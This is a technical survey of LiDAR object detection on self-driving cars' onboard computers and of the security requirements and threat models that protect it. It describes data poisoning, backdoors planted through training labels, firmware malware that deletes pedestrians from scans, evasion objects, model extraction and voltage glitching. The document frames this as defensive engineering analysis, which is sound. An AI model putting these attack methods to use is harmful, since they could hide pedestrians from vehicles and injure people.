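# Security requirements and threat models for LiDAR perception on the onboard computers of self-driving cars

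## How a self-driving car finds objects with LiDAR on its own computer

LiDAR perception is the part of a self-driving system that turns laser measurements of a car's surroundings into a list of nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. LiDAR, short for "light detection and ranging", is a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. A neural network called the detector uses these measurements to draw a labelled 3D box around each object. The detector runs on a computer inside the car, typically ten or twenty times a second. The rest of the driving software uses the boxes to steer and brake. An attacker can interfere with the process that produces the boxes at any stage, from the collection of training data to the chip in a parked car.

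### From laser pulse to point cloud

A LiDAR sensor fires short pulses of infrared light and detects the echoes with photodiodes, which turn light into an electrical signal. Light travels at a known speed c, so an echo that arrives after a time t comes from a surface at distance ct/2. For an object 30 metres away, t is about 200 nanoseconds. The distance and the direction of the pulse together give the surface's position. Rotating units spin a vertical stack of lasers to scan all 360 degrees. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, lists rotating models with 16 to 128 laser channels and maximum ranges of 100 to 300 metres.

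One LiDAR sweep produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that usually each have a brightness value. The two public driving datasets that researchers use most in this field are KITTI and nuScenes. KITTI's sensor has 64 beams and delivers 10 scans a second, while the nuScenes sensor has 32 beams and delivers 20 (Chandorkar, Tercan and Meisen, 2025, *Rethinking Backbone Design for Lightweight 3D Object Detection in LiDAR*). To keep up, a detector must process each scan within 100 milliseconds for KITTI and 50 for nuScenes.

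A point cloud differs from a photograph in ways that affect all later processing. Kim and Kaur (2024) explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that the points follow no fixed grid and come in no meaningful order, and that their density varies greatly across the scene. They also note that when a surface absorbs the pulse, or glass lets it through, no echo comes back, so the result looks the same as empty space.

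### Points, voxels and pillars

Neural networks for photographs rely on convolution, in which a small filter slides over neighbouring pixels. LiDAR points do not lie on a grid and have no fixed neighbours, so a LiDAR detector either works on the raw points or first sorts them into a grid.

PointNet is the best-known design for raw points. It runs every point through the same small network and then combines the results with an operation that does not depend on the order of the points, such as taking the maximum. Other detectors divide the space into voxels, small boxes that are the 3D counterpart of pixels, and process them with 3D convolutions. Voxel detectors tend to be more accurate but require a lot of computation. A grid of pillars, which are vertical columns standing on a flat map of the ground, requires less. A pillar holds exactly the same points as the stack of voxels at that spot,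 as *Voxel or Pillar* (2023) points out, but it does not divide them by height.

PointPillars, the detector that Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018), in *PointPillars*, introduced, shows how the pillar approach works in practice:

1. The software divides the ground into squares 16 centimetres wide. For cars it covers 70.4 metres ahead and 40 metres to either side, which makes 220,000 pillars. About 97 per cent of them are empty.
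2. Each point starts with four numbers, its three coordinates and its reflectance. The software adds five more: the point's offsets from the average of all points in its pillar, and from the pillar's centre.
3. A small PointNet turns the points of each pillar into a single list of 64 numbers.
4. The software writes these lists back to their places on the ground. The result is a "pseudo-image", a view from above with 64 channels where a photograph has red, green and blue.
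5. An ordinary 2D convolutional network, the backbone, processes the pseudo-image at several scales.
6. A detection head compares each place with template boxes, or anchors. The pedestrian anchor is 0.6 by 0.8 metres and 1.73 metres high. The head outputs a score for each class and corrections to the anchor's position, size and heading. A final step discards boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one.

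PointPillars also limits each scan to 12,000 pillars and each pillar to 100 points. When a scan exceeds either limit, the software keeps a random sample, and when it falls short, the software pads the data with zeros, so the network always receives an input of the same size. In Lang and colleagues' published comparison, PointPillars processed 62 scans a second, compared with 20 for SECOND and 4.4 for VoxelNet, two voxel detectors of the time.

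More accurate detectors have appeared since, but PointPillars remains a common choice for embedded systems, partly because it is easy to convert for deployment. *SPARK* (2026), a study of perception for autonomous racing, notes that standard deployment tools handle PointPillars' dense 2D backbone well but support sparse 3D backbones poorly. CenterPoint, a newer detector, can run on these tools, but engineers have to split it into several sub-models and write custom code for some operations.

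### Why a distant pedestrian is hard to detect

The beams of a LiDAR spread out with distance, so fewer of them land on a given object. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) works through an example with a 16-channel sensor, 2 degrees between its scan planes, and a person 1.7 metres tall. At distance d, the planes are d × tan 2° apart. At 10 metres the gap is 35 centimetres, and at most five planes can cross the person. At 50 metres the gap is 1.75 metres, and at most one can. If a 128-channel sensor with a 40-degree field of view has evenly spaced channels, about seven can cross the same person at 50 metres. The horizontal gaps also widen, so doubling the distance leaves roughly a quarter of the points.

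Smaller objects also return fewer points. In measurements with a 128-beam roadside sensor, *MR-LiDAR* (2026) found that a bicycle at about 20 metres returned about as many points as a car at 40. The Waymo dataset, another public benchmark, reserves its harder level for objects with five points or fewer, according to *Image-Guided Semantic Pseudo-LiDAR Point Generation for 3D Object Detection* (2024). *Walking Further* (2026) reports that detecting pedestrians beyond 30 metres remains a significant challenge. The original PointPillars limited its detection range for pedestrians to 48 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about three and a half seconds.

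The difference appears in test scores. Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma (2026) trained PointPillars on KITTI in *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT*. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding real objects and penalises false detections. On scenes of moderate difficulty, PointPillars scored 78.5 for cars and 50.6 for pedestrians, even though KITTI lets the predicted box fit less closely for pedestrians than for cars.

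### From boxes to brakes

A tracker links the boxes from one scan to the next and uses the changes in position to calculate each object's speed and direction. *PRISA* (Bang, Abubakr and colleagues, 2026), a roadside LiDAR system for intersections, outputs a typical record of each object's position, velocity, heading, length, width and class. The planning software predicts where the objects will go and chooses a path and a speed, with the help of a localization module that places the car on a map. The control software then turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

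Kim and Kaur stress that planning relies on the output of perception. It does not normally use the laser points themselves, so if the detector draws no box around a pedestrian, the plan leaves her out unless another sensor detects her.

Most robotaxis also have other sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that LiDAR provides precise 3D geometry, cameras capture colours and street signs, and radar measures velocity and works through rain and fog. The company also says that it has replaced many specialised modules, such as separate detectors for pedestrians and cars, with fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses data from all three sensors into objects and learned features that are not human-readable, while a separate onboard layer checks every proposed trajectory.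 Some competitors rely increasingly on a single "end-to-end" system, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The stand-alone LiDAR detector is thus a research model that does not represent any one company's car. How far a finding about it applies to a fused system depends on whether the other sensors and checks catch the error.

### The computer in the car

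The onboard computer is built around a system-on-chip, which combines general-purpose processor cores with a graphics processor or a dedicated neural processor for neural-network arithmetic on one piece of silicon. The chip maker NVIDIA sells one of the better-documented examples. For its DRIVE AGX Thor developer kit, NVIDIA (2025) lists up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 64 gigabytes of memory and a system power of 350 watts. For the previous generation, DRIVE AGX Orin, it lists 254 trillion operations a second. These are the supplier's peak figures, and they do not directly show how fast a given detector will run.

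On NVIDIA's embedded chips, the processor cores and the built-in graphics processor share the same physical memory, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA for Tegra*. A desktop graphics card has its own memory. Sharing memory avoids copying a scan between the processor cores and the graphics processor, but the detector then uses the same memory as everything else that runs on the chip.

Object detection shares this hardware with other tasks, and a car has neither the space nor the energy for a large server. Chandorkar and colleagues measured how much slower detection runs on a small device. PointPillars processed 60 scans a second on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 12 on a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory, which NVIDIA makes for robots and other embedded uses. They do not state the numerical precision. At that speed, the Nano can keep up with a sensor that delivers 10 scans a second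 but not one that delivers 20. CenterPoint could not run on the Nano because it ran out of memory.

Sending the scans to a data centre would remove these limits but make braking depend on a mobile connection. Chandorkar and colleagues cite unreliable networks, limited bandwidth and data privacy as reasons against it. Bang and colleagues emphasise timing, because safety-critical work needs an answer within a guaranteed time and network delays vary. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during a one-second network delay.

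### The life of a model

Most of the work of building the car's detector happens outside the car. First, vehicles record scans on the road. People or software then label the scans by drawing the correct box around every object. Labelling by hand is slow. For *Walking Further*, three annotators spent about 80 hours on 4,500 scans. Large operators use automatic labelling tools instead. During training, an algorithm compares the detector's boxes with the labelled ones and adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes, to reduce the errors. Waymo describes a continuous loop in which automated systems select useful driving data, label it, retrain the models and test them in simulation before release.

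The trained model is often too large or too slow for the car, so engineers compress it. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", which is how Waymo fits its models into its vehicles. Pruning removes weights or whole filters that contribute little to the output. Quantization stores and computes the network's numbers with fewer bits, typically using 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32).

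Fuengfusin and colleagues give the rule for INT8. A value x becomes the integer

q = clamp(round(x / s), −128, 127), with s = max|x| / 127

where "clamp" cuts off anything outside the range and max|x| is the largest magnitude that appears when engineers run a few sample scans through the network, a step known as calibration. If the largest magnitude is 12.7, the step size s is 0.1, and 3.14 becomes 31, which stands for 3.1. A single outlier of 127 raises s to 1. The same 3.14 then becomes 3, and 0.4 disappears altogether. LiDAR data are full of such outliers, and the effect on PointPillars was drastic. The table gives the group's results on a Jetson Orin, with accuracy averaged over cars, cyclists and pedestrians at moderate difficulty.

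| Numerical precision | Time per scan | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32.9 ms | 64.6 |
| FP16 (16-bit floating point) | 18.3 ms | 64.6 |
| INT8, no retraining | 14.8 ms | 13.1 |
| INT8, retrained | 14.8 ms | 58.2 |
| INT8 with the first layer in FP16, no retraining | 14.3 ms | 61.4 |
| INT8 with three layers in FP16, retrained | 18.4 ms | 64.5 |

Plain INT8 quantization without retraining reduced the pedestrian score from 50.6 to 1.7. Keeping three sensitive layers at 16 bits restored the accuracy, but it also eliminated the speed gain over FP16 on this device. The times cover only the compiled network, not tracking or planning. A converted model needs its own tests, because good scores for the original model guarantee little about how the converted one will perform.

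A compiler then translates the network into a program for one particular chip. As is common, Fuengfusin and colleagues exported their model from PyTorch, the framework they had trained it in, to an exchange format called ONNX. They then used NVIDIA's compiler, TensorRT, to turn the ONNX file into an "engine" file. TensorRT merges neighbouring layers and selects fast routines for the hardware. This can make a network much faster, even on a desktop card. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) reports that CenterPoint took 80 milliseconds per scan in PyTorch on an RTX 3090 and 10 milliseconds in TensorRT.

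The finished file reaches the car as part of an over-the-air update, a software package that the manufacturer sends by radio link. Before release, the manufacturer signs the package digitally with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the package. Secure boot also checks signatures each time the computer starts. A small program that the chip maker built into the hardware checks the next piece of software and runs it only if its signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way, up to the operating system. Whether these checks extend to the detector's engine file depends on how the manufacturer has set them up. A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but the check does not detect faults that a model acquired in training.

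## What has to be protected, and what the onboard computer changes

A signature on the update package protects only one of many steps. A changed label, a stolen key or a late scan could each lead to the same accident, but each needs a different protection. Security engineers therefore start by listing the assets, the things worth protecting, and what must stay true of each.

One damage scenario serves as the example from here on. A car with no supervising driver approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h. A woman is on the crossing in plain view of the LiDAR, but the detector draws no box around her and the car does not brake. Kim and Kaur point out that a false object can also injure passengers by triggering emergency braking. The missed pedestrian is more serious, and an attack on any of the assets below could contribute to it.

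### Assets and properties

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) applies the three traditional properties of computer security to chips that run neural networks. Confidentiality means outsiders cannot read an asset. Integrity means nobody has altered it without permission. Availability means it is there when the system needs it, and the paper mentions autonomous driving as a use in which a late decision can do real harm.

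The manufacturer should also be able to trace who made the training data and software, and how, because many parties handle them before anything reaches the car. Integrity checks alone cannot show this, since a doctored dataset can arrive exactly as the attacker made it.

| Asset | Properties that matter most | How an attack on it could hide the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Integrity, known origin | The detector learns from doctored scans to overlook people under certain conditions |
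| Labels | Integrity, known origin | Missing or misplaced boxes make people count as background during training |
| Training and conversion code | Integrity, known origin | Altered code plants a fault even though the data are clean |
| Weights | Integrity, confidentiality | Altered weights weaken detection; stolen weights help an attacker design an object or signal that hides her |
| Keys for signing and decryption | Confidentiality | With a stolen signing key, an attacker can pass off a tampered model as genuine |
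| Compiled model | Integrity, known origin | The car runs a different file from the one that the manufacturer tested |
| Sensor stream | Integrity, availability on time | Her points are missing from the scan, or the scan arrives late |
| Detector output | Integrity, availability on time | Her box disappears or reaches the planning software too late |

Keeping the model's weights secret matters for safety as well as for commercial reasons. In a systematization of knowledge (*SoK*), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars. They found that attackers without inside knowledge mostly targeted cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar relied on white-box assumptions, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. Secrecy therefore makes a LiDAR attack harder to prepare, but it cannot be the only defence, because every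 car contains a copy of the weights that its owner can try to extract.

### What a delay costs in metres

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres a second, so a LiDAR that delivers 10 scans a second produces one scan every 1.39 metres. If detection is half a second late, the car travels another 6.9 metres and the sensor delivers five more scans.

Suppose the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for hard braking on a dry road. It needs v²/2a = 13.9²/14, or about 13.8 metres, to stop. A car that starts braking at that distance from the woman stops just short of her. If it starts half a second later, it has only 6.9 metres left and hits her at about 35 km/h.

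We can use the same figures to work out how long an attacker would need to keep her hidden. The original PointPillars had a detection range of 48 metres for pedestrians. The sensor delivers about 25 scans between that distance and the last point at which the car can still stop. If she steps out from behind a parked van when the car is 20 metres away, it delivers only four. These counts leave out planning and brake response times, so the attacker would need to hide her for fewer scans than this.

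Delay also reduces the value of a correct detection, because the object has moved by the time the detector outputs its box. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* compares ordinary average precision on nuScenes with a version that accounts for latency. CenterPoint's score, at 80 milliseconds per scan, fell from 56.3 to 46.7, while PointPillars' score, at 34 milliseconds, fell from 39.0 to 38.0. CenterPoint still scored higher, but its lead shrank by about half.

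An attacker can try to cause such a delay. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another review of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles, includes a form of spoofing (sending false signals to a sensor) that makes LiDAR detection take longer.

### Why perception on embedded hardware is a separate concern

The case for treating onboard perception as a security problem of its own rests on five premises:

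1. The detector's output drives the car without a human check.
2. Attackers can induce errors in that output.
3. The hardware is in other people's hands.
4. The manufacturer copies one model to a whole fleet.
5. Defences compete with the detector for time, memory and power.

Other systems meet some of these conditions. An attacker can also fool an image classifier in a data centre, but its operator controls the building and can add servers if a defence needs them. A phone's owner has physical access to it, but a mistake by its photo software rarely injures anyone. The self-driving car differs from these systems because it meets all the conditions, so the argument weakens if any of them does not hold.

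### Cameras and radar as a check

Whether a human checks the output depends on the car. In a driver-assistance system, the driver is supposed to watch the road and may see the woman in time. A robotaxi has no driver, but it can still brake if its cameras or radar detect her.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensor fusion, the combination of data from several sensors, seriously hinders attacks on a single sensor. They also found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against systems that use fusion. The success rates of the other 55 may therefore overstate the danger to a real car. The same gap leaves the protective effect of fusion largely untested. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, of which 41 manipulated the sensor input and only six attacked the fusion stage. Researchers who found a weakness in one sensor often recommended fusion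 without testing whether it worked.

A second sensor helps only if the software handles disagreements between the two well. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software pairs bounding boxes that overlap enough. Designers have to decide how the car should respond to a camera box with no matching LiDAR box. A car that brakes for every such box will also brake for the camera's false alarms, but if it brakes only when both sensors detect an object, an attacker needs to blind only one of them. Weighting the sensors by their past reliability is a compromise, but the software may then rely most on the LiDAR to judge whether the road ahead is clear.

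In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) planted malware in the firmware (the built-in software) of a LiDAR on a real vehicle. The vehicle also had working cameras and ran its normal production software. When the malware stopped the LiDAR data altogether, the vehicle made an emergency stop. But when the malware deleted the points of a traffic barrel in the vehicle's path, the false data looked normal and the vehicle drove into the barrel.

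The evidence is narrow. Hallyburton and Pajic demonstrated each effect once, on a tactical vehicle rather than a passenger car, and the LiDAR's manufacturer, Ouster, helped modify the firmware in a closed test environment. They did not examine how the vehicle's software combined data from its sensors. Their test shows that a healthy camera does not always prevent the collision, but we cannot infer from it how often a robotaxi with more sensors and different software would fail.

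### Missed scans and the tracker

The tracker provides a second line of defence because it can keep tracking an object through a few missed detections. It also makes many published attack success rates hard to interpret. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) examined attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from cameras. They filmed the altered signs from different distances, measured how often the detectors missed them, and fed these rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and vehicle controls.

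The most effective attack made the detector miss the sign in 71 per cent of cases on average. Yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 miles an hour. The attacks worked poorly at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 miles an hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and one detector found the altered sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker had already registered the sign by the time the car had to brake.

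An attack's success rate per scan can mislead, as the pedestrian example shows. If an attack hides her in 70 per cent of scans, the misses are independent, and one detection is enough to make the car brake, then the chance of missing her in 25 scans in a row is 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500. For the four scans after she steps out from behind a van, it is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Real trackers often need more than one detection before they accept a new object, which helps the attacker.

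Wang and colleagues then designed attacks that took the car's braking distance and driving software into account. These raised the rate of stop-sign violations from zero to around 70%. The tracker, which had defeated attacks designed without considering it, was much less effective against an attacker who planned for it.

An attacker who can choose the moment may need very few errors. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) searches for perception errors that make a planner fail in simulation. In a left-turn scenario, it found failures with as few as one, two or six missed detections, combined with errors in the position and orientation of objects. The search inserted these errors directly into the perception output, so the result shows how sensitive the planner is to them. Producing exactly those errors through a real sensor would be considerably harder. Kim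 and Kaur also note that LiDAR point clouds are less susceptible to adversarial attacks than images.

Tracking helps least when the fault is inside the model. Misses caused by an awkward viewing angle come and go as the car moves, but a model that has learned to ignore pedestrians with a particular feature may miss them in every scan while that feature is visible. Altered weights also persist, because a chip that only runs a finished model does not normally update them. As Lee and colleagues explain, a corrupted value can therefore affect every later result until something detects it.

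### Physical access

An attacker with physical access to the car could also cut the brakes. If the goal is to harm one particular passenger, that is probably easier than tampering with a neural network, and protecting the detector would not prevent it. But brake damage tends to show at the next stop or trigger a warning light, while a tampered detector could pass ordinary tests and fail only when a certain object appears. Carmakers also guard the electronic controls of steering and braking more closely than the sensors, according to Hallyburton and Pajic.

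The more important reply is that the attacker does not need to touch the victim's car. He can buy, rent or salvage one of the same model and study it for months. From that one car he may learn:

- the detector's architecture and weights, which are the same in every car with that software version;
- which objects or signals hide a pedestrian, because he can repeat his tests until one works reliably;
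- how the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emission changes as it handles secrets. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker can train an analysis program on a purchased device and then use it against others of the same type;
- any key that the manufacturer has put into every car.

With this knowledge, an attacker could place an object that fools the detector beside a crossing and wait for any car of that type. To replace the models in other cars, he would still need the manufacturer's signing key, a flaw in the update system or access to each car. How much he can learn about the other cars by opening one depends partly on their design. Separate keys for each car limit the damage, but all the cars still share one detector.

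Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, showed that an attacker with physical access can defeat the protections of the Tegra X2, an NVIDIA chip that they say Tesla used for its Autopilot. Working on a development kit, they used cheap equipment to briefly disturb the chip's power supply. This let them bypass secure boot and extract keys that protect later stages of the start-up software. They wrote that such an attack could change how a car reacts to human obstacles, but they did not try this on a car. NVIDIA confirmed the weakness in the X2 and earlier chips and said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. The result therefore applies to an older generation, but it is still a useful warning because a firmware update cannot easily repair the affected chips and cars stay on the road for many years.

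### One model, many cars

Carmakers collect their own training data and can label them in-house, which is a substantial barrier to poisoning. An outsider cannot simply add a scan to such a collection, as they could publish a doctored image that a web crawler might pick up. We can learn little from experiments with public datasets about how often an attacker could get past this barrier.

A company that controls its vehicles still can't control everything they record, because they drive on public streets where anyone can park a car or put up an object. An employee or contractor with legitimate access can change a file. The sensor may also come from another company. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that third parties often write LiDAR firmware and that the companies that build it into a vehicle rarely inspect it. They add that if an attacker alters the software before the supplier signs it, the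 signature will still be valid. Calibration tables and settings may have no signature, even though they affect the sensor's output.

Because many cars run copies of the same software, one successful attack can affect all of them. Hallyburton and Pajic note that an attacker who sends false laser signals has to do so again for each attack, while one compromised firmware image can reach every sensor in a production run. A detector model spreads in the same way, so if a hidden fault makes it overlook people who carry a certain object, every car with that version will have the fault. Ordinary mechanical failures mostly affect one car at a time, so a second car that passes the crossing a minute later has a good chance of detecting the woman. If both cars use the same faulty model, the second is likely to miss her too.

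The shared model also makes repair easier, because a manufacturer that discovers the fault can quickly send a corrected version to the whole fleet. But someone has to notice the fault first, and one that appears only under rare conditions may go unnoticed until an accident.

### The cost of defences

A defence that checks each scan has to share the time between scans with the detector. Chandorkar and colleagues ran PointPillars on a Jetson Orin Nano at 12 scans a second, or about 83 milliseconds per scan. With a sensor that produces 10 scans a second, that leaves about 17 milliseconds for the tracker, the planner and any security check. Their own variant, DensePointPillars, was only slightly slower on the same device, at 9 scans a second, but it could no longer keep up with the sensor.

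Cars have much faster computers than the Nano, and even a modest computer can have time to spare. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), a roadside system on a Jetson Orin NX, which draws at most 30 watts, completed 96 per cent of its object lists within 50 milliseconds, against a deadline of 100. Defences can therefore sometimes fit, but engineers have to reserve computing capacity for them. In a car, larger models, more cameras and other functions that also improve safety need the same capacity. Published timings often overstate the spare time because, according to the roadside study, most researchers report only the time the detector takes and leave out preprocessing, tracking and communication.

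Protections built into the chip can greatly increase its size and power use. Lee and colleagues report that many designs that hide a chip's power consumption from an eavesdropper need at least about twice the area and power to run at the same speed, and one used 5.5 times the energy. These were mostly small research circuits, so the figures may not carry over to a commercial car chip. Encrypting and checking all data in external memory protects both the weights and the intermediate results, but the work grows with the amount of data moved between memory and processor. Simple checksums on the weights add far less overhead. They catch many accidental or crude changes but lack the mathematical guarantees of cryptography, and an attacker who knows the method may be able to alter several bits without changing the checksum.

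### The requirements in plain words

These considerations lead to eight requirements in the case of the woman on the crossing. Carmakers use formal risk assessments and standards to turn such requirements into ratings and tests.

1. The manufacturer knows where every training scan and label came from and can detect later changes.
2. The manufacturer can reconstruct which data, code and settings produced a released model.
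3. The manufacturer tests the compiled model that will run in the car, including on scenes with pedestrians, and does not rely on tests of the original alone.
4. The car runs only models that the manufacturer has released, and it detects changes to the weights while it is driving.
5. Keys from one car do not open or control another, and the safety of the fleet does not depend on the weights staying secret.
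6. The car detects false or missing sensor data, including data from a sensor whose own software an attacker has altered.
7. The boxes reach the planning software before a fixed deadline with all defences switched on, and the car responds safely if they are late.
8. No single compromised sensor or model can hide a visible pedestrian for so long that the car can no longer stop.

Some of these requirements conflict. A car that stops whenever its sensors disagree protects pedestrians, but it also lets an attacker halt traffic easily, and a sudden stop on a fast road can itself cause a collision. A car that tolerates more disagreement is harder to halt but easier to deceive. Engineers can settle this only by stating which attackers they expect, how long the car may leave a disagreement unresolved, and how many unnecessary stops they will accept.

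## How threat models are framed

Engineers write a threat model to specify what they expect an attacker to want, know, have access to and be able to do. For example, they might assume an attacker who wants the detector to miss pedestrians at one particular crossing. He owns a car of the same type as the victim's and has copied the model's weights from its onboard computer. He can leave an object beside the road but cannot touch the victim's car, and he starts after the manufacturer has released the model.

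If any of these sentences changes, the defence has to change too. Stronger encryption of the weights might stop this attacker, but it would not protect against an annotator who deleted pedestrian labels two years before the release.

### Goal, knowledge, access and timing

The goal is the failure the attacker wants to cause. Attacks on LiDAR detection have five main goals: to hide a real object, create a fake one, change an object's class, delay the output, or steal the model. A wrong class can be dangerous even when the bounding box is in the right place, because planning software may predict different motion for a car than for a pedestrian. Stealing the model is often a step towards one of the other goals.

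Knowledge is what the attacker can find out about the system. A black-box attacker, unlike a white-box one, knows neither the model's architecture nor its weights. Researchers use "grey-box" loosely for anything in between. Khan and colleagues apply the term to an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. *Beyond Crash* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving, applies it to one who has the weights but cannot see the victim's live outputs or planned route. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a critique of defences for neural networks, avoids this ambiguity by listing each item separately: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, any randomness in the defence, and whether the attacker can query the model.

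An attacker without the weights can build a surrogate, his own stand-in for the victim's model. He prepares the attack on the surrogate and hopes that it also works on the real detector. If he can query the real model, he can instead try many inputs and keep the changes that help. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the attacker has the car's computer on a workbench and can feed it digital scans and read the output, he could make 1,000 queries in about 100 seconds on a detector that handles 10 scans a second. If he has to rearrange a real object in front of a car for each query, at a minute per attempt, 1,000 queries take about 17 hours.

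Access covers what an attacker can reach: the data, the training process, the model, the chip, the sensor or the road. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) separates what an attacker can observe from what they can alter. An attacker who can change the model's weights may need no other access, but one who can only read them still needs a way to influence what the sensor measures.

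Threat models usually classify an attack as happening before or after deployment. NIST's guide distinguishes a training stage from a deployment stage, which leaves no obvious place for compressing and compiling a finished model. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses five phases: design, development, testing, deployment and inference, where inference means the model's everyday operation. The finer division is useful for cars because an attacker could swap the compiled file after the manufacturer has tested it and before any car has run it.

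### NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by the property the attacker violates. Their guide, NIST AI 100-2, covers both generative AI and "predictive AI", which includes detectors. They count LiDAR data as a form of image. The table lists their categories for predictive AI, with examples from the pedestrian case. Each identifier follows the prefix "NISTAML".

| Property violated | Category and identifier | Example in a LiDAR system |
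|---|---|---|
| Availability | Energy-latency attack (.014) | A crowded false scene slows the detector, so the woman's box arrives late |
| Availability | Data poisoning (.013), clean-label poisoning (.012), model poisoning (.011) | Corrupted training makes the detector worse at everything |
| Integrity | Evasion (.022), black-box evasion (.025) | An object beside the road makes a sound detector miss her |
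| Integrity | Targeted poisoning (.024), clean-label poisoning (.012) | The detector learns to fail in a few chosen scenes |
| Integrity | Backdoor poisoning (.023), clean-label backdoor (.021) | The detector misses anyone who carries a certain object |
| Integrity | Model poisoning (.026) | Someone alters the weights so that the detector overlooks her |
| Privacy | Model extraction (.031) | A car's owner recovers the architecture or weights |
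| Privacy | Reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) | An outsider learns something about the scans used in training |
| Supply chain | Model poisoning (.051) | A supplier delivers a model that contains malicious code |

Since June 2025, the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' guide has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index of identifiers begins, so anyone citing the identifiers should check for a corrected edition.

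The guide also describes attackers by six capabilities. An attacker may control the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs to a deployed model, or may be able to query the model. The sixth entry is a restriction on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker cannot change the labels.

The NIST list leaves out much of car security. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computing platform to ordinary cybersecurity, and they exclude faults that arise without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. A thief who defeats secure boot to copy the model's weights has attacked the platform, which the list doesn't cover. If he then uses the weights to design an object that hides a person from the car's perception system, that is an evasion attack, which the list does cover. A carmaker that worked only from the list would plan for the object but overlook the break-in.

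Malware that deletes a pedestrian's points inside the LiDAR sensor is harder to classify. The attacker controls the detector's input, as in an evasion attack. But the detector makes no mistake, because the scan it receives shows an empty road, so training a more robust detector would not help.

### Who holds which kind of access

An attacker's job, property or location largely determines what he can reach. Six positions cover the route from training data to the road:

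- A data contributor can add or change training scans, and sometimes labels. A student who uploads recordings to a public dataset is one example, and an annotator at a labelling firm is another.
- A training contractor handles the model before its release. An engineer at an outside firm that compresses a carmaker's detector could change the code, the weights or the compiled file.
- The owner of a car has its onboard computer in his garage. He may have bought a wreck at auction for that computer alone. He can try to read the model, take measurements on the chip and replace files in his own car.
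- A remote intruder comes in over a network, perhaps with a stolen password for the update server. He may reach many cars at once, but only as far as the software he has broken into allows.
- A sensor supplier writes the software inside the LiDAR. One of its developers could alter scans before the car's computer receives them.
- A passer-by has only the road. He can leave an object on the pavement or aim a laser at an approaching car.

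Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the model's later input. For example, an annotator could plant the backdoor and an accomplice could carry the trigger to a crossing.

### What published LiDAR papers assume

Researchers make different assumptions about what an attacker can do. The attacker corrupts training data in two papers on backdoors, *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) and *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026), but controls a single sensor in *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

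| Field | Chaturvedi and colleagues | Parsons and Li | Hallyburton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Shrink or remove an object's box | Make pedestrians and cyclists appear as cars | Cause emergency braking or a collision |
| Knowledge | The LiDAR's wavelength, nothing about the model | Nothing about the victim's model; uses a surrogate | The sensor's data format and datasheet, nothing about the model |
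| Way in | A public dataset | Data collection or distribution | Remote access, an update or the supply chain |
| What the attacker alters | Some scans and their labels, later the scene | Some scans but no labels, later the scene | One sensor's data, in real time |
| Defender's checks | None stated | Review of labels and data cleaning | Limits on point counts, packet timing and the order of echoes |
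| Rest of the driving system | Absent from the threat model, though some tests use camera–LiDAR fusion | Not stated | Fusion, tracking, prediction and control |

Both backdoor papers describe their threat model as realistic, but they disagree about whether the attacker can edit labels. Chaturvedi and colleagues assume the attacker can. Parsons and Li consider this implausible because annotations in public datasets are reviewed and carmakers that label their own data tightly control the process. Their objection is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider, but weaker if the attacker is an annotator or reviewer, whose job is to edit labels. A paper should therefore state which kind of attacker it assumes.

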